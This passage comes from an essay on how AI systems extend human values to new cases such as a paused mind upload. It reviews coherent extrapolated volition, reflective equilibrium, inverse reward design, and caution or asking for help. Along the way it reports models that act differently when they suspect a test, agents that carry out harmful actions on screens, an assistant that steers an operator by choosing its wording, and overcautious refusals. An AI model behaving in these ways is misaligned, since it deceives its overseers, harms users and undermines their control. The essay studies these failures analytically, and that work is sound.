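new requirements at random and test the system on 1/ε situations for each, with a matching set of tests on the training requirements. For an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, that means 3,506 new requirements and 10 situations for each. The 53 tests that Jagadeesh and colleagues used are far fewer, and nobody drew them at random from everything people want.

Even a test of the recommended size could miss the cases that worry pessimists. If one requirement in 10,000 concerned paused minds, a random draw of 3,506 would have about a 70% chance of including none of them. A system that completely failed every such requirement would raise the overall average by at most 0.0001. Developers could include more of these rare requirements, but somebody would have to say what counts as failing each one. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua acknowledge that choosing requirements that faithfully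 capture our intentions remains an open problem. Their theory can therefore show that a system extends values well to requirements it hasn't seen, provided people can write those requirements down.

Some models also say they suspect they are being tested, and they may behave differently when they do. Good behaviour in a test could therefore reflect either good values or a guess about what the testers want. Jagadeesh and colleagues accept that their training may have improved scores partly by making the model better at recognising tests, and OpenAI raises the same possibility about midtraining.

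Using real conversations reduces this problem. Sixteen of the tests by Jagadeesh and colleagues drew on what people had asked OpenAI's models, and the model trained on good traits did better on 14 of them. The average gain was 3.6 percentage points, compared with 9.1 across all 53 tests, though the real conversations may have left less room for improvement. This solution isn't available for uploads because nobody has ever made one, so a model that encountered a paused upload in a data centre today would have strong evidence that the situation was invented.

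## Specifying a procedure instead of an answer

Nobody today can write down the right answers to questions about paused uploads, but people might agree on a way to produce them. Values can be specified indirectly, by naming a procedure or a judge, much as someone who can't decide how to divide an estate can write a will that leaves the decision to a sister. The will doesn't have to specify who gets the house, but it does have to identify the sister, and a careful lawyer would add what happens if she dies first or if a cousin threatens her.

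In the fourth step of the collapse argument, stating the right extension counts as specifying values. People may be able to avoid that step if they only need to state how to find the right extension. But the same difficulty may arise in the clause about the cousin.

### What people would want if they knew more

The best-known procedure is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). Yudkowsky (2004) introduces it in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is inside. The diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would respect his decision, but in a fairly ordinary sense he wants box B. Yudkowsky calls this Fred's volition. He proposes that a very powerful AI act on the volition of humanity, meaning what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had developed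 further together.

Yudkowsky had in mind a system with influence over the whole future, and would rather it set a few general rules than manage individual lives. Whether anyone may delete a paused mind is the kind of question a general rule would cover. To answer it, the AI would use a model of people and work out how their wishes change under these steps:

1. Give them the facts. Some people may approve of deletion only because they think that nobody can restart the file. If somebody can, they are in Fred's position.
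2. Let them think for longer. Yudkowsky imagines someone who plans to get a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, and who would find a much simpler way after another week's thought. People who think for longer about the upload may notice that the operator could move it to cheap tape storage.
3. Make them more like the people they wish they were. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred decides to kill Steve out of hatred, although he believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it. With less hatred, he would be horrified by the plan. Similarly, someone might feel nothing for a mind without a face but wish that faces mattered less to them.
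4. Let them influence one another, since nobody forms values alone in a padded cell.
5. Compare the results, and act only where they agree well enough.

For the last step, Yudkowsky considers how unpredictable a wish is, how much it contradicts itself, and how hard it would be to explain to the person as they are now. A strong and clear wish held by 10% of people can outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60%. The system also needs more agreement to bring about something specific than to prevent something.

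Suppose that 55% of the modelled people would allow the deletion and 45% would forbid it, but that small changes to the model reverse the majority. Yudkowsky advises leaving options open in such cases. Only deletion would close an option, so the system would keep the upload, without needing a theory of personal identity. (Later in the same essay, Yudkowsky doubts whether the first version should include the detailed rules about agreement, because they might make it too hard to improve.) The advice would help less if the operator needed the space to rescue a second upload from a failing disk, because either choice would then close an option.

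Working out what people would conclude about digital minds might also involve creating some. If the AI simulates people in enough detail, the simulations may be conscious, and the AI would switch them off when it finished. Yudkowsky considers requiring that the simulations not be sentient, and hopes rough predictions about whole populations would be good enough. But this requirement needs a definition of a sentient simulation, and he worries that the requirement could prevent the AI from working out how people would define one.

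Even if the procedure is a good aim for an AI, it doesn't give people something to check the AI against, which they need according to the collapse argument. People who don't know what they would want after long reflection can't tell whether the AI has predicted it correctly. They could check parts of its work. For example, developers could ask a model to predict how 200 people's views on uploads would change during a month of reading and debate, then have those people do the reading and debate and compare the results. But this would only test predictions about a month of reflection, and CEV might require the equivalent of centuries.

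### Adjusting principles and cases

People can carry out the other well-known procedure, reflective equilibrium, themselves. They adjust their principles and their judgments about cases until the two fit. Goodman described the method for rules of induction in 1955, and the philosopher John Rawls later named it and applied it to justice. As Carlsmith describes it, judgments about cases carry some weight, but people can give up a judgment that conflicts with a principle if the principle is attractive enough in other ways, such as its simplicity.

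For the paused upload, one might start from the judgment that killing the cooled surgical patient is murder, and explain it with the principle that nobody may destroy anything from which a person could resume living. Suppose an upload who is awake and well backs herself up every hour. After a year she has 8,760 backups, and the principle forbids deleting any of them. Most people would find this absurd, so they might amend the principle to protect only the last remaining thing from which a person could resume living.

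The amended principle needs more work. Suppose the upload keeps one backup for forty years, and by then she disagrees with her younger self about nearly everything. She may delete the backup if they are still the same person, but if they aren't, she would be deleting the last trace of someone else. People can decide about the upload in the data centre without settling this, because if that upload has no other copy, every version of the principle so far forbids deleting it.

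### Philosophy as a way of extending concepts

Carlsmith thinks this kind of work is a large part of philosophy. A philosopher might define knowledge as justified true belief and then test the definition on unusual cases. Someone who glances at a stopped clock when it happens to be right has a justified true belief about the time, but most people wouldn't call it knowledge. The philosopher then has to change the definition or reject the common judgment. Familiar uses of a word are like training data, and philosophy is one way people extend the word to new cases.

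Carlsmith asks for "human-like" rather than correct philosophy because he doubts that there is always a correct way to do it. His example is whether people may use pigs in medical experiments. Different intelligent species would probably agree about whether a new machine was safe, but perhaps not about the pigs. So Carlsmith suspects that teaching an AI to do ethics is more like raising it in a particular culture than teaching it mathematics. People differ too, and he leaves open whose way of reflecting an AI should follow.

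The resemblance need not be perfect. An AI with a slightly inhuman idea of honesty, which it extends in a slightly inhuman way, might still be honest whenever it matters. Carlsmith accepts that difficult borderline cases demand a closer match, but adds that such cases sometimes matter less. People who value life needn't care much whether a self-copying pattern in a computer program is alive, because it lacks most of what they value in living things. This is less reassuring about the upload, because it lacks a body and people disagree about whether the body was part of what mattered.

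Carlsmith expects advanced AIs to be capable of this by default because a system that surpasses people at everything will also be better at predicting what they would conclude. Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* likewise suggests that machines could plausibly mimic whatever gives people such knowledge, and that improved versions of current models might make competent philosophical decisions. One reader of Carlsmith's essay was less confident about the timing because human examples and evaluations of philosophy are slow and expensive to produce. AIs might therefore overtake people in most other fields while their philosophy remained poor or distorted.

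Carlsmith worries more about the disposition to reason this way, which is hard to train partly because ethics has no ground truth. Developers can only observe what people come to agree on, which may be wrong. Carlsmith recommends collecting examples of people extending a concept during real decisions, and letting AIs reflect on their own values in contained settings to see where they end up. This would specify a procedure mostly by example, without having to describe human reflection in words, but the AI's inductive bias then determines what it learns from the examples.

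### Free choices in the procedure

Someone has to decide whose reflection counts, and Yudkowsky chooses everyone alive when the procedure starts. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the proposal, argues against including other mammals from the start because that might be a permanent mistake, whereas people can give mammals a say later if they would want to on reflection. The proposal includes some humans who can't currently object to anything, such as young children and any revivable cryonics patients (people stored at very low temperatures in the hope of revival), partly because they will be present in the future.

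A paused upload is much like a revivable cryonics patient. If it is a living person, its wishes count, and it probably wishes to continue, but if it is only a file, it has no wishes. So, as with Ada's copies, someone has to decide before the deliberation begins whether uploads have a say. The argument about the future doesn't settle this, because the upload will be present only if nobody deletes it. One upload among eight billion people would hardly affect the result, but several billion could reverse it.

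Arbital also considers the possibility that 90% of people, even after reflection, would accept a world in which they had rights but could create artificial people and hurt them. It suggests letting the project's contributors, after the same kind of reflection, approve or reject the overall result. If they rejected it, the AI would repeat the procedure without the parts of people's decision-making that would lead them to ignore others' welfare if they had the power to. This might protect artificial people, but it would do so by deciding beforehand which motives should count.

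What people learn while they reflect can matter just as much. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. Should an altruist's ideal self read it? The altruist may see the change as brainwashing before reading the novel and as insight afterwards. Full information seems to require reading it, but the altruist still wants to know whether the change would be an improvement.

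The order in which people learn about cases can also affect their conclusions, even if they all eventually learn the same facts. Suppose that Beth and Carl each keep their first conclusion for as long as they can. Beth hears about the cooled patient first and concludes that anything that could resume living is a person. When she hears about the hourly backups, she decides that they are all one person and that only the last needs protection. Carl hears about the backups first and concludes that a stored copy is merely a record. When he hears about the patient, he decides that his conclusion doesn't apply, because a body in a hospital isn't a record. Both views are consistent, so going over the cases again gives neither of them a reason to change, and they disagree about the paused upload.

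Carlsmith asks what could make one way of idealizing people more authoritative than another. The theory he is examining holds that nothing is valuable independently of what ideal reflection produces, so its supporters can't choose a procedure because it finds the true values. They could use whatever procedure a person already endorses, but people are often torn about how to reflect, and they can be wrong about it. Or they could use the procedure the person would endorse if they were ideal, but this is circular, like choosing a voting system by a vote under the best voting system. Bad procedures can also win the endorsement of the people they produce. Someone brainwashed into loving paperclips might be grateful for the brainwashing, believing it had shown them how wonderful paperclips are.

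Carlsmith shows how strange the results could be by describing "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe wants a world of intricate light patterns bouncing off tiny mirrors, can't explain why in terms the present Joe could understand, and thinks creating happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith doesn't know whether to trust him. He grants that different procedures may agree on a lot, since few of his possible ideal selves would want to maximize helium. But he concludes that where they disagree, people can't leave the choice to their hypothetical selves and have to decide for themselves whom to become.

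### Small errors and bad endpoints

In the exchange with Barnett, Soares warned that small flaws in an AI's model of human reflection would compound. Whether they do depends on how reflection treats earlier mistakes. Suppose that each step of reflection adds an error of 1 unit and multiplies the existing error by k. After n steps, the total error is

1 + k + k² + … + kⁿ⁻¹

| Steps of reflection | k = 0.9 | k = 1 | k = 1.1 |
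|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.5 | 10 | 16 |
| 50 | 9.9 | 50 | 1,164 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 100 | 137,796 |

If k is below 1, later reflection partly corrects earlier mistakes, and the error stops growing. If k is above 1, mistakes lead to bigger mistakes, and a slightly worse model of human reflection can give a completely different result. Nobody has measured anything like k for moral thinking, and it probably differs between questions. For example, people would probably discover a mistake about whether a file will restart. But a society that wrongly decides uploads aren't people may stop listening to the uploads, who would be the first to object, and its mistake could easily grow.

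Armstrong objects that idealizing people could end badly. He thinks the process is vulnerable to negative attractors, bad states that reflection tends to move toward and then stay in, although he considers Yudkowsky's most recent version less vulnerable. Suppose someone wishes they felt less guilt. A version of them with less guilt has fewer qualms about removing more of it, and so on. The last version feels none, deletes uploads to save a few pounds, and is satisfied with what it has become. The person approved of every step, and the AI may have predicted each one perfectly.

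Armstrong prefers concept extrapolation, which doesn't require constructing an ideal person first. An AI can start the process with little or no knowledge of human psychology. The method avoids the gradual corruption of a whole character, but it still needs a way to choose when a concept has several plausible successors, as "voter" does.

Yudkowsky describes a possible safeguard called a "Last Judge", a person who looks at the predicted outcome and can only approve or stop it. He recognises that a judge who stopped every future that seemed horrifying would probably also stop some moral progress. Even most abolitionists in America in 1800 would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and if they had seen the year 2000, they might have begun to doubt abolition.

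### Values with a suspicious origin

Reflective equilibrium gives weight to judgments people already have, and some of these may not deserve it. Peter Singer objected in 1974 that they might be left over from abandoned religions, or from customs that once helped a group survive. Dale and Saad use an analogy to explain a similar worry about evolved values. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it.

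Dale and Saad argue that evolutionary origins can affect nearly every part of a procedure. If people wanted to leave digital minds out of the deliberation only because of the kinds of partners their ancestors could cooperate with, the case for leaving them out would be weak. Similarly, if natural selection gave people their ideas of fairness because these made cooperation possible, that may bear on which procedures are fair.

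Designers therefore have to decide which values with such a history, if any, reflection should discard. Keeping them all would preserve ancestral prejudices, but discarding them all might leave hardly anything to reflect with. Designers could let the people reflecting decide, but what those people discard will depend on which values they still hold when they hear the argument.

Dale and Saad would rather have an AI change its values too little than too much in response to such arguments, because people can often make a missed improvement later, while a wrong change in a powerful system might be catastrophic. They worry, for instance, that an AI that had learned to reject prejudice against other species because that prejudice has tribal origins might go on to reject the importance of friends and family.

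Their own proposal is a parliament of AIs with different philosophical outlooks, which could act only if a large share of its members agreed. Suppose each of three members would wrongly vote to delete an upload 10% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, all three would do so only 0.1% of the time, but if they shared the same bias, they would still all do so 10% of the time. The models that Ashkinaze and colleagues tested tended to make the same mistakes, so a parliament would need members that differed more than these. The parliament would also work badly where doing nothing is dangerous, such as when driving on a motorway.

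### Short descriptions and later corrections

Even so, naming a procedure can be much easier than listing verdicts. A child who knows the hundred sums of two single digits and how to carry can add any two numbers, including numbers that nobody has added before. People can also agree on a procedure while they disagree about its results. Arbital gives the example of two physicists whose estimates of the electron's mass differ by a factor of a million. Neither would accept an AI programmed with the other's figure or with a number in between, but both could accept an AI that weighs the evidence. People who disagree about uploads might likewise agree on a fair way to decide.

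But the electron has a definite mass whichever method physicists choose, and everyone agrees on how to carry a digit, whereas the steps of CEV are much less clear. Arbital concedes that even a phrase like "know more" seems complicated and value-laden, and says an AI would probably have to learn from people first how to do what they mean. So the short description works only for a system that already interprets human concepts well. Optimists think training can produce such a system, while pessimists wanted a specification so that they could check whether training had produced one.

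A stronger argument for procedures is that people can correct them along the way. Yudkowsky doesn't expect programmers to get the first version exactly right. It has to work well enough to find out what procedure people would prefer, which can then replace it. He therefore wants the first version to avoid irreversible steps. He starts with a collective decision instead of giving everyone separate control over their own future, because a group can later choose to divide control, but people who have divided it might not be able to recombine it. Deleting an upload is also irreversible, whereas an operator who wrongly keeps one can still delete it later.

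### Whether the regress ever ends

Someone has to choose the procedure, and we can ask which procedure they should use to choose it. Carlsmith found that he could always add to the procedure. If ten copies of him think for a thousand years and another ten check every step, he could instead ask for a hundred copies, or a billion years, or someone to check the checkers.

If nobody may rely on a procedure until another procedure has approved it, this regress never ends and no procedure can be used. But that requirement rules out written answers too. A pessimist who checks an AI against a statement about uploads has to trust the people who wrote it, and by the same standard would need another statement to check them against. Nobody could trust ordinary human reflection either, because people were reflecting long before anyone tried to specify how.

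People still often manage without a specification. A reply in the discussion of *Value generalisation 2* points out that people often recognise an unfamiliar situation without thinking it through in words, and mentions the psychologist Gary Klein's research on expertise. In one of Klein's cases, a fire officer ordered his crew out of a house shortly before the floor collapsed, and couldn't at first explain what had alarmed him. But he had attended many fires and seen how they turned out. Nobody has comparable experience with uploads, so people's ability to reflect without instructions is weak evidence that they will reflect well about uploads.

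Yudkowsky ends the regress by starting with people as they are now. Asking how you would define wisdom if you were wiser is circular, because you need a definition to know which changes would make you wiser. But you can ask how you would define it if you knew more facts, and then let that better-informed self improve the definition. Yudkowsky admits that different reasonable starting points might lead to different final procedures, each best by its own standard.

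How much the choice of starting point matters depends on something like k, the factor by which each step multiplies the distance between two paths. If the paths start 10 units apart and k is 0.9, they will be about 0.05 apart after 50 steps, and the designers' choice of starting point will hardly matter. If k is 1.1, they will be more than 1,000 apart, and that choice will largely determine the result.

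The regress therefore isn't vicious, but ending it requires some choices that no earlier procedure has approved. Before people can begin a long deliberation about uploads, somebody has to decide who takes part and what nobody may do in the meantime. Those are value judgments, so naming a procedure doesn't entirely avoid the fourth step of the collapse argument. These judgments are far less demanding than a verdict on every kind of digital mind, and people can revise most of them as they go. But if they leave the paused upload out of the deliberation and the operator deletes it, they can't make up for that by deciding later that it should have had a say.

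## Caution, asking and following instructions when no answer is settled

The system in the data centre might not need a view about paused uploads, because it could notice that this file is unlike the others, leave it alone and ask someone. If an AI could always do this, it would never have to extend human values to new cases, and it would matter much less that past judgments don't settle those cases.

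### A written goal as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues turned this kind of caution into a method in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017). They imagine an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target across dirt paths and grass. Suppose her reward function gives 1 point for the target, 0.1 for each square of dirt and −0.2 for each square of grass. It has no entry for lava, because she didn't expect the robot to encounter any.

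A robot that took the reward literally would treat lava as worth nothing either way. Inverse reward design treats what Alice wrote as evidence of what she wants, and it takes account of the map she had in mind when she wrote it. It has three steps:

1. Assume that Alice is more likely to write a reward the better it makes the robot behave on the training map, by the standard of what she really wants. The probability that she writes a given reward is proportional to exp(βV), where V is the true value of the resulting behaviour and β measures how good she is at writing rewards.
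2. Use Bayes' rule to work out how probable each candidate for her true reward is, given what she wrote.
3. On a new map, take the route whose worst score under the plausible candidates is highest.

Suppose the training map offers two routes to the target, one over three squares of dirt and one over three squares of grass. Alice's reward sends the robot over the dirt. If grass is really worth −0.2 to her, the dirt route is worth 1.3 and the grass route 0.4, so her reward picks the better route. If grass is really worth +0.5, the grass route is worth 2.5 and her reward picks the worse one. With β = 5, and only these two behaviours to choose between, she is 400 times more likely to have written such a reward if grass is worth −0.2 than if it is worth +0.5. The robot can therefore be fairly sure that she doesn't value grass highly. But neither route contains lava, so V is the same whatever lava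 is worth, and her reward gives no evidence about lava's value.

On the new map, a short route crosses two squares of dirt and one of lava, and a long route crosses two of dirt and three of grass. The robot considers three possible values for lava:

| True value of a lava square | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −8.8 | 0.6 |
| 0 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| +10 | 11.2 | 0.6 |
| **Worst case** | −8.8 | 0.6 |
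| **Average** | 1.2 | 0.6 |

The cautious robot takes the long route. A robot that averaged over the candidates would drive into the lava, as the literal robot would, because averaging discards the uncertainty that the method identifies.

In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that their cautious robot avoided lava much better than the literal one, even when it had no lava detector and only 50 raw measurements of each square. Both robots did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target. The cautious robot's inference became harder because the classifier's labels aren't a simple weighted sum of the raw measurements. In another version, two sensors had always agreed until the robot encountered lava, when one sensor's reading matched the target and the other's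 matched grass. The robot went to a square that both sensors identified as the target. This is a reasonable way to apply a concept when its usual signs no longer occur together, as long as they all still agree on some case.

The method can make a robot too cautious, as the last candidate in the table shows. Because the robot treats uncertain outcomes as bad, it avoids a pot of gold as carefully as lava, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that it will need to ask the designer further questions. The method also can't be expected to work unless the candidates include something close to the true reward. A system whose candidates all value files by their size and age would delete the upload without detecting any risk.

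### Noticing that a case is new

In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut proposes a research programme centred on caution. In Plaut's example, a robot that learned to make coffee on clear worktops finds a vase in its way. Its training doesn't settle whether breaking the vase would be good, bad or neutral. Developers can't include every such object in training, and people can't watch every robot all the time. Plaut therefore wants agents that recognise unfamiliar situations, ask for help, and do something safe until help arrives.

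A more capable learner would have the same need. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes comparing a system's mistakes with those of a theoretical predictor that no feasible learner can outperform. If an image classifier identifies water birds by the water behind them, and the ideal predictor does too, the fault lies in the data rather than the algorithm. The paper also mentions proposals to restrain very capable agents using the uncertainty that even an ideal learner would have.

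Recognising unfamiliar situations is hard, however. Plaut and colleagues returned to CoinRun, the game in which agents learned to run to the end of the level instead of to the coin, and let the agent hand control to a mentor. Several sophisticated novelty detectors did no better than asking at random. One of the two best methods was to ask with a small fixed probability at every moment, which made an agent more likely to have asked the longer it spent on a level. Plaut notes that this works only because running to the wrong place does no harm in CoinRun. Deleting a file takes only a moment, so the upload would be gone before the system had spent long enough on the task to be likely to ask.

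In tests of 15 language models on multiple-choice questions, the probability a model assigned to its chosen answer helped predict whether that answer was correct, and it was a better predictor in more capable models. But those questions had known answers. In the upload case, a model's inductive bias could make it confident of a verdict that the human record doesn't support.

Looking new is also different from raising a new moral question. *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (2025) distinguishes input changes that leave the correct output the same from those that change it, and adds that a detector can't learn to separate familiar from unfamiliar cases where they overlap. A detector would flag the torture of an upload as very unusual, though the verdict is clear. It could miss the new moral question raised by a paused upload on a disk, which could look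 like any other large file left unopened for ten years.

The same difficulty limits a theorem by Liaw and Plaut about agents that have nobody to ask. Their agent can act or abstain, and it gradually learns how far from familiar cases it can safely act. The proof assumes that the value of acting doesn't fall too suddenly as cases become less familiar. For example, if acting is worth 1 in a familiar case and loses at most 2 for each unit of unfamiliarity, it can't do harm within half a unit. Measured by size, format and age, the upload might be a hundredth of a unit from an old weather archive. Plaut answers that a suitable measure would put such cases far apart, just as a doctor's measure would separate two nearly equal spots on an X-ray if the risk of cancer rose sharply between them. That is correct, but a measure that puts uploads far from weather archives already reflects a judgment about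 what matters.

An agent may carry on even when it recognises a reason to stop. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen, on tasks such as making bookings. The agents carried out between 18% and 51% of the harmful actions. When the researchers separately showed the same models the same pages and asked what to do, the models answered "stop" for 81–89% of the harms they committed as agents. Interrupting agents just before the final click to ask whether to proceed reduced harmful confirmations by 17 to 27 percentage points when the crucial fact was on the record in front of them. When they had read it in an email several screens earlier, they said "stop" only 2–14% of the time.

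Simple instructions can make language models safer. In another of Plaut's projects, 12 models carried out 144 simulated tasks, and a separate model scored their safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. Telling the models to quit whenever they couldn't rule out harm, or didn't know enough to judge, raised safety by 0.40 points on average and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. Merely mentioning that they could quit raised safety by 0.17. No prompt urged safety without mentioning quitting, so it is unclear how much the option to quit contributed.

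### Following instructions with imperfect concepts

An AI could also leave unfamiliar questions to the people who instruct it. It would still need concepts such as honesty and obedience, and these might differ from ours. Carlsmith (2025) argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that such an AI could be safe anyway.

He accepts that an AI with slightly wrong values could create a nearly worthless world if it pursued distant outcomes with enormous power. But an instruction-following AI would apply its concepts mainly to its own actions, rejecting any that didn't follow its instructions. It would obey an order to shut down, even though it could then obey no further orders, because it wouldn't be trying to maximize its obedience over time.

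Carlsmith compares this with recognising cats. An image classifier can identify cats in unfamiliar photographs even though it represents them differently from us and carefully altered images can fool it. Creating the most catlike image possible would require a concept much closer to the human one. Similarly, an AI with an idea of honesty slightly different from ours might be trustworthy enough, since two honest people also differ in strange cases and we can often trust both.

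So an AI's concepts don't have to be right everywhere. In the dangerous situations it actually meets, the AI must either follow instructions or fail in ways that aren't catastrophic, such as doing something odd rather than seizing power. Carlsmith thinks pessimists have mostly shown that an alien concept will fail somewhere. They would need to show that a small difference in how an AI rejects forbidden actions usually leads to disaster in the cases that arise, and he hasn't seen a good argument for that.

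The AI's other goals can still lead it to plans that its concepts misjudge. Suppose it looks for the most profitable plan it considers honest, and its concept of honesty wrongly passes 1% of dishonest plans. If two dishonest plans are more profitable than the best honest one, the chance that at least one of them passes is about 2%. If fifty are, it is about 40%, assuming the errors are independent. Carlsmith's answer relies partly on limiting what the AI can do, so that fewer dangerous plans are available, and partly on testing it at the level of ability it will have in use. Making the AI care more about honesty would help up to a point, but an AI that cared too much might refuse useful work for fear of a tiny lie. Carlsmith still finds the prospect of relying on powerful AIs with alien motivations extremely frightening, and wants people to move to something better as soon as they can.

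His argument is most convincing about the dangers it mainly concerns. Killing everyone or escaping human control violates an instruction, and it takes little philosophy to see that. But an AI could avoid these dangers and still delete the upload because the operator told it to. Following instructions then leaves the question of whether the upload is a person to the operator, who may not realise that there is anything to decide.

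### When doing nothing is also a choice

Liaw and Plaut's theorem assigns abstaining a value of exactly 0. That suits a robot that can stop in an empty corridor, but not the computer that runs Ada's election. If the computer holds back until someone settles whether copies may vote, the thirty copies don't vote and Ada's side loses. Similarly, if an upload reports agony and begs to be switched off for good, leaving it running might be torture, and obeying might be killing.

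Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show in an appendix that worst-case planning depends on which option is given a value of zero. Suppose that deleting the paused upload is 1 unit better than keeping it if it is only a file, and 100 units worse if it is a person. If keeping it is set to zero, deleting it scores 1 or −100, so the cautious choice is to keep it. If deleting it is set to zero, keeping it scores −1 or 100. The worst case for keeping it is now −1, so the same rule favors deletion, even though nothing about the upload has changed. A robot that plans this way stays where it is when in doubt because someone has set the value of its starting position to zero.

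Designers can avoid this by comparing each option with the best one available in the same circumstances. Keeping the upload is then at most 1 unit worse than the alternative, and deleting it is at most 100 units worse, whichever option counts as zero. This comparison requires only a rough idea of how bad each mistake would be, not a theory of personal identity. It helps little when both mistakes are equally bad, as when a disk has room for only one of two uploads.

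Caution can also involve acting. The operator could save the state of the upload in agony and pause it, which would end any suffering and leave both reviving and deleting it possible. So the objection shows that an AI can't always stay neutral by doing nothing, but in many cases people can find an action that keeps the important choices open. They usually have to prepare it beforehand, since an AI can't save and pause a mind unless someone has built the means to do so.

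### Asking without steering the answer

Asking depends on concepts that new technology can also stretch. Yudkowsky once argued that people couldn't even build an AI to make what they mean by paperclips, because its search for the best way to make them would end in borderline objects that it classified differently than people do. Having the AI ask us whether each object is a paperclip would raise the same problem for "ask", "us" and "say yes". Carlsmith replies that a concept only needs to withstand the pressure an AI will actually put on it, and that the pressure is lower if the AI isn't maximizing anything defined by the concept.

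That is a good reply about paperclips, but consent is harder. Suppose the person who was uploaded had signed a form agreeing that the paused upload could be deleted after ten years. The upload may have consented if it is the same person, but not if it is someone new. The operator could run the upload and ask it, but this would wake a mind that might otherwise never have woken, and the operator would then have to decide what to do if it said no.

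Carlsmith's main example is manipulation. He thinks people care a great deal, even on reflection, about the difference between being persuaded and being manipulated, and that it would be an existential catastrophe if AIs came to manipulate humanity systematically. Yet people understand the difference poorly. Brainwashing is clearly manipulative, but it is much less clear when emotional rhetoric is. Very capable AIs would face this question constantly and in unfamiliar forms, because they could predict and control people's reactions far better than parents can with children or advertisers with customers. Even an AI that sincerely wanted to avoid manipulating anyone would have to decide what counts as manipulation.

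An AI often couldn't settle the matter by asking people. The situation might be too complicated for a person to understand, such as an exchange involving a million bots and an intricate data structure, or there might be no time to ask. People's answer might also depend on how the AI describes the case, and the AI can tell which description will lead to which answer.

The upload shows how easily this last problem arises. An assistant could ask the operator, "May I remove a large file that nobody has opened for ten years?" or "May I destroy the only copy of someone's mind?" Neither question contains a lie, but if the assistant knows that the operator will say yes to the first and no to the second, it decides the answer by choosing which one to ask.

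Developers could test for this by putting each question to a hundred operators. If 90 approved the first and 15 the second, the approvals would mostly reflect the wording, and the assistant should treat the matter as undecided. The test requires no definition of manipulation, but it doesn't show which description is fair, and it can't cover every choice of words in a long conversation.

Carlsmith would like to postpone most of the philosophically delicate questions. People could first build AIs that don't seize power and that help with work where slightly alien concepts do little harm. They could then use them to develop more human-like AIs, or to enhance human thinking, before relying on AI for something like a policy on settling space. The question of manipulation can't be postponed this way, because the AIs that help with the research will already be able to manipulate the researchers.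 If avoiding manipulation requires a very human-like concept of it, people need to give AIs that concept before they have AI help in developing it.

This is the strongest case for the collapse argument among the proposals for caution, though it is conditional. Ordinary concepts already exclude lies, threats and hidden persuasion, and developers can limit how much an AI tailors its words to a particular person. It is unknown whether that would be enough for systems much more persuasive than people.

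### Asking people who don't know

Some errors are impossible to learn from. In a problem that Plaut calls "Heaven or Hell", an agent chooses between two actions, one of which leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Nothing in its experience indicates which is which, and it can't try both. It can choose correctly if it asks a mentor who knows the answer. Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent that asks for help in unfamiliar situations can come to perform almost as well as its mentor while asking less and less often. The proof assumes that the agent can measure how similar situations are and that what it has learned carries over between similar ones.

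The mentor's performance is the standard in this theorem. If the mentor wrongly thinks that uploads are just files, the agent will learn to delete them almost as reliably as the mentor would. If the mentor has no idea, asking leaves the agent with the same two options and no help in choosing between them. Human judgment is often weakest in the unfamiliar cases where a cautious AI would ask.

Asking can still be worthwhile when nobody knows the answer. It lets people gather facts or consult those affected by the decision, and it leaves someone accountable for the result. Where there is no right answer, as with Tom's two uploads and Maria, a decision by the people concerned may be all anyone can want. The reply "we don't know yet" is also useful to a system that can wait.

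Asking can become unworkable when there are too many questions. If a million AI agents each ask one question a day, and a person can properly consider a hundred a day, answering them takes 10,000 people. With fewer people, either the agents wait or their supervisors start approving requests without thinking. Plaut accepts that asking may become impractical and argues that, where the stakes are high, nobody should use agents that people can't at least partly supervise. He recognises that companies may do so anyway under commercial pressure.

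### Which decisions can wait

Plaut distinguishes errors that nobody can reverse from errors that nobody can repair. If an official wrongly turns a voter away, no one can undo that moment, but the town can hold the vote again. Nobody can repair the deletion of an upload's only copy. Waiting makes sense when it leaves later mistakes repairable and doesn't itself do serious damage:

| Question | What people can do while they wait | When they can no longer wait |
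|---|---|---|
| May the operator delete the paused upload? | Keep the file | The disk is failing and there is no other |
| Which of Tom's uploads is Maria's husband? | Let the three of them make their own arrangements | Perhaps never |
| Do copies get a vote? | Limit copying before elections | The copies exist and the vote is due |
| May machines replace soldiers and police? | Keep forces that depend on many willing people | The machines are in service and a few people control them |
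| What counts as manipulation? | Restrict how AIs persuade people | People already depend on persuasive AIs for advice |

Mistakenly allowing copying is harder to reverse than mistakenly forbidding it. A town that forbids copying for five years can allow it later, though someone will have lost five years of liberty. But once it allows copying, a town can't return to where it was without killing people or taking away their votes. The same reasoning favours keeping human soldiers for now.

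Carlsmith points out that people constantly get philosophical questions wrong, from whether a hot dog is a sandwich to whether a remark was dishonest, usually without disaster. Such mistakes can do harm, but they threaten the whole future only if they permanently set it on the wrong course. He suggests that early decisions about settling space and governing the world after advanced AI could do this. People might postpone those decisions if every powerful group agreed to wait, but one group that went ahead could settle them for everyone.

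The rules that make waiting possible have to be specified first. For the upload, "don't delete the only copy of anything that might be a mind" would be enough to protect it while people argued about personal identity. The rule is short and leaves nearly every hard question open, but it works only if somebody has labelled the file so that the system can identify what is in it.
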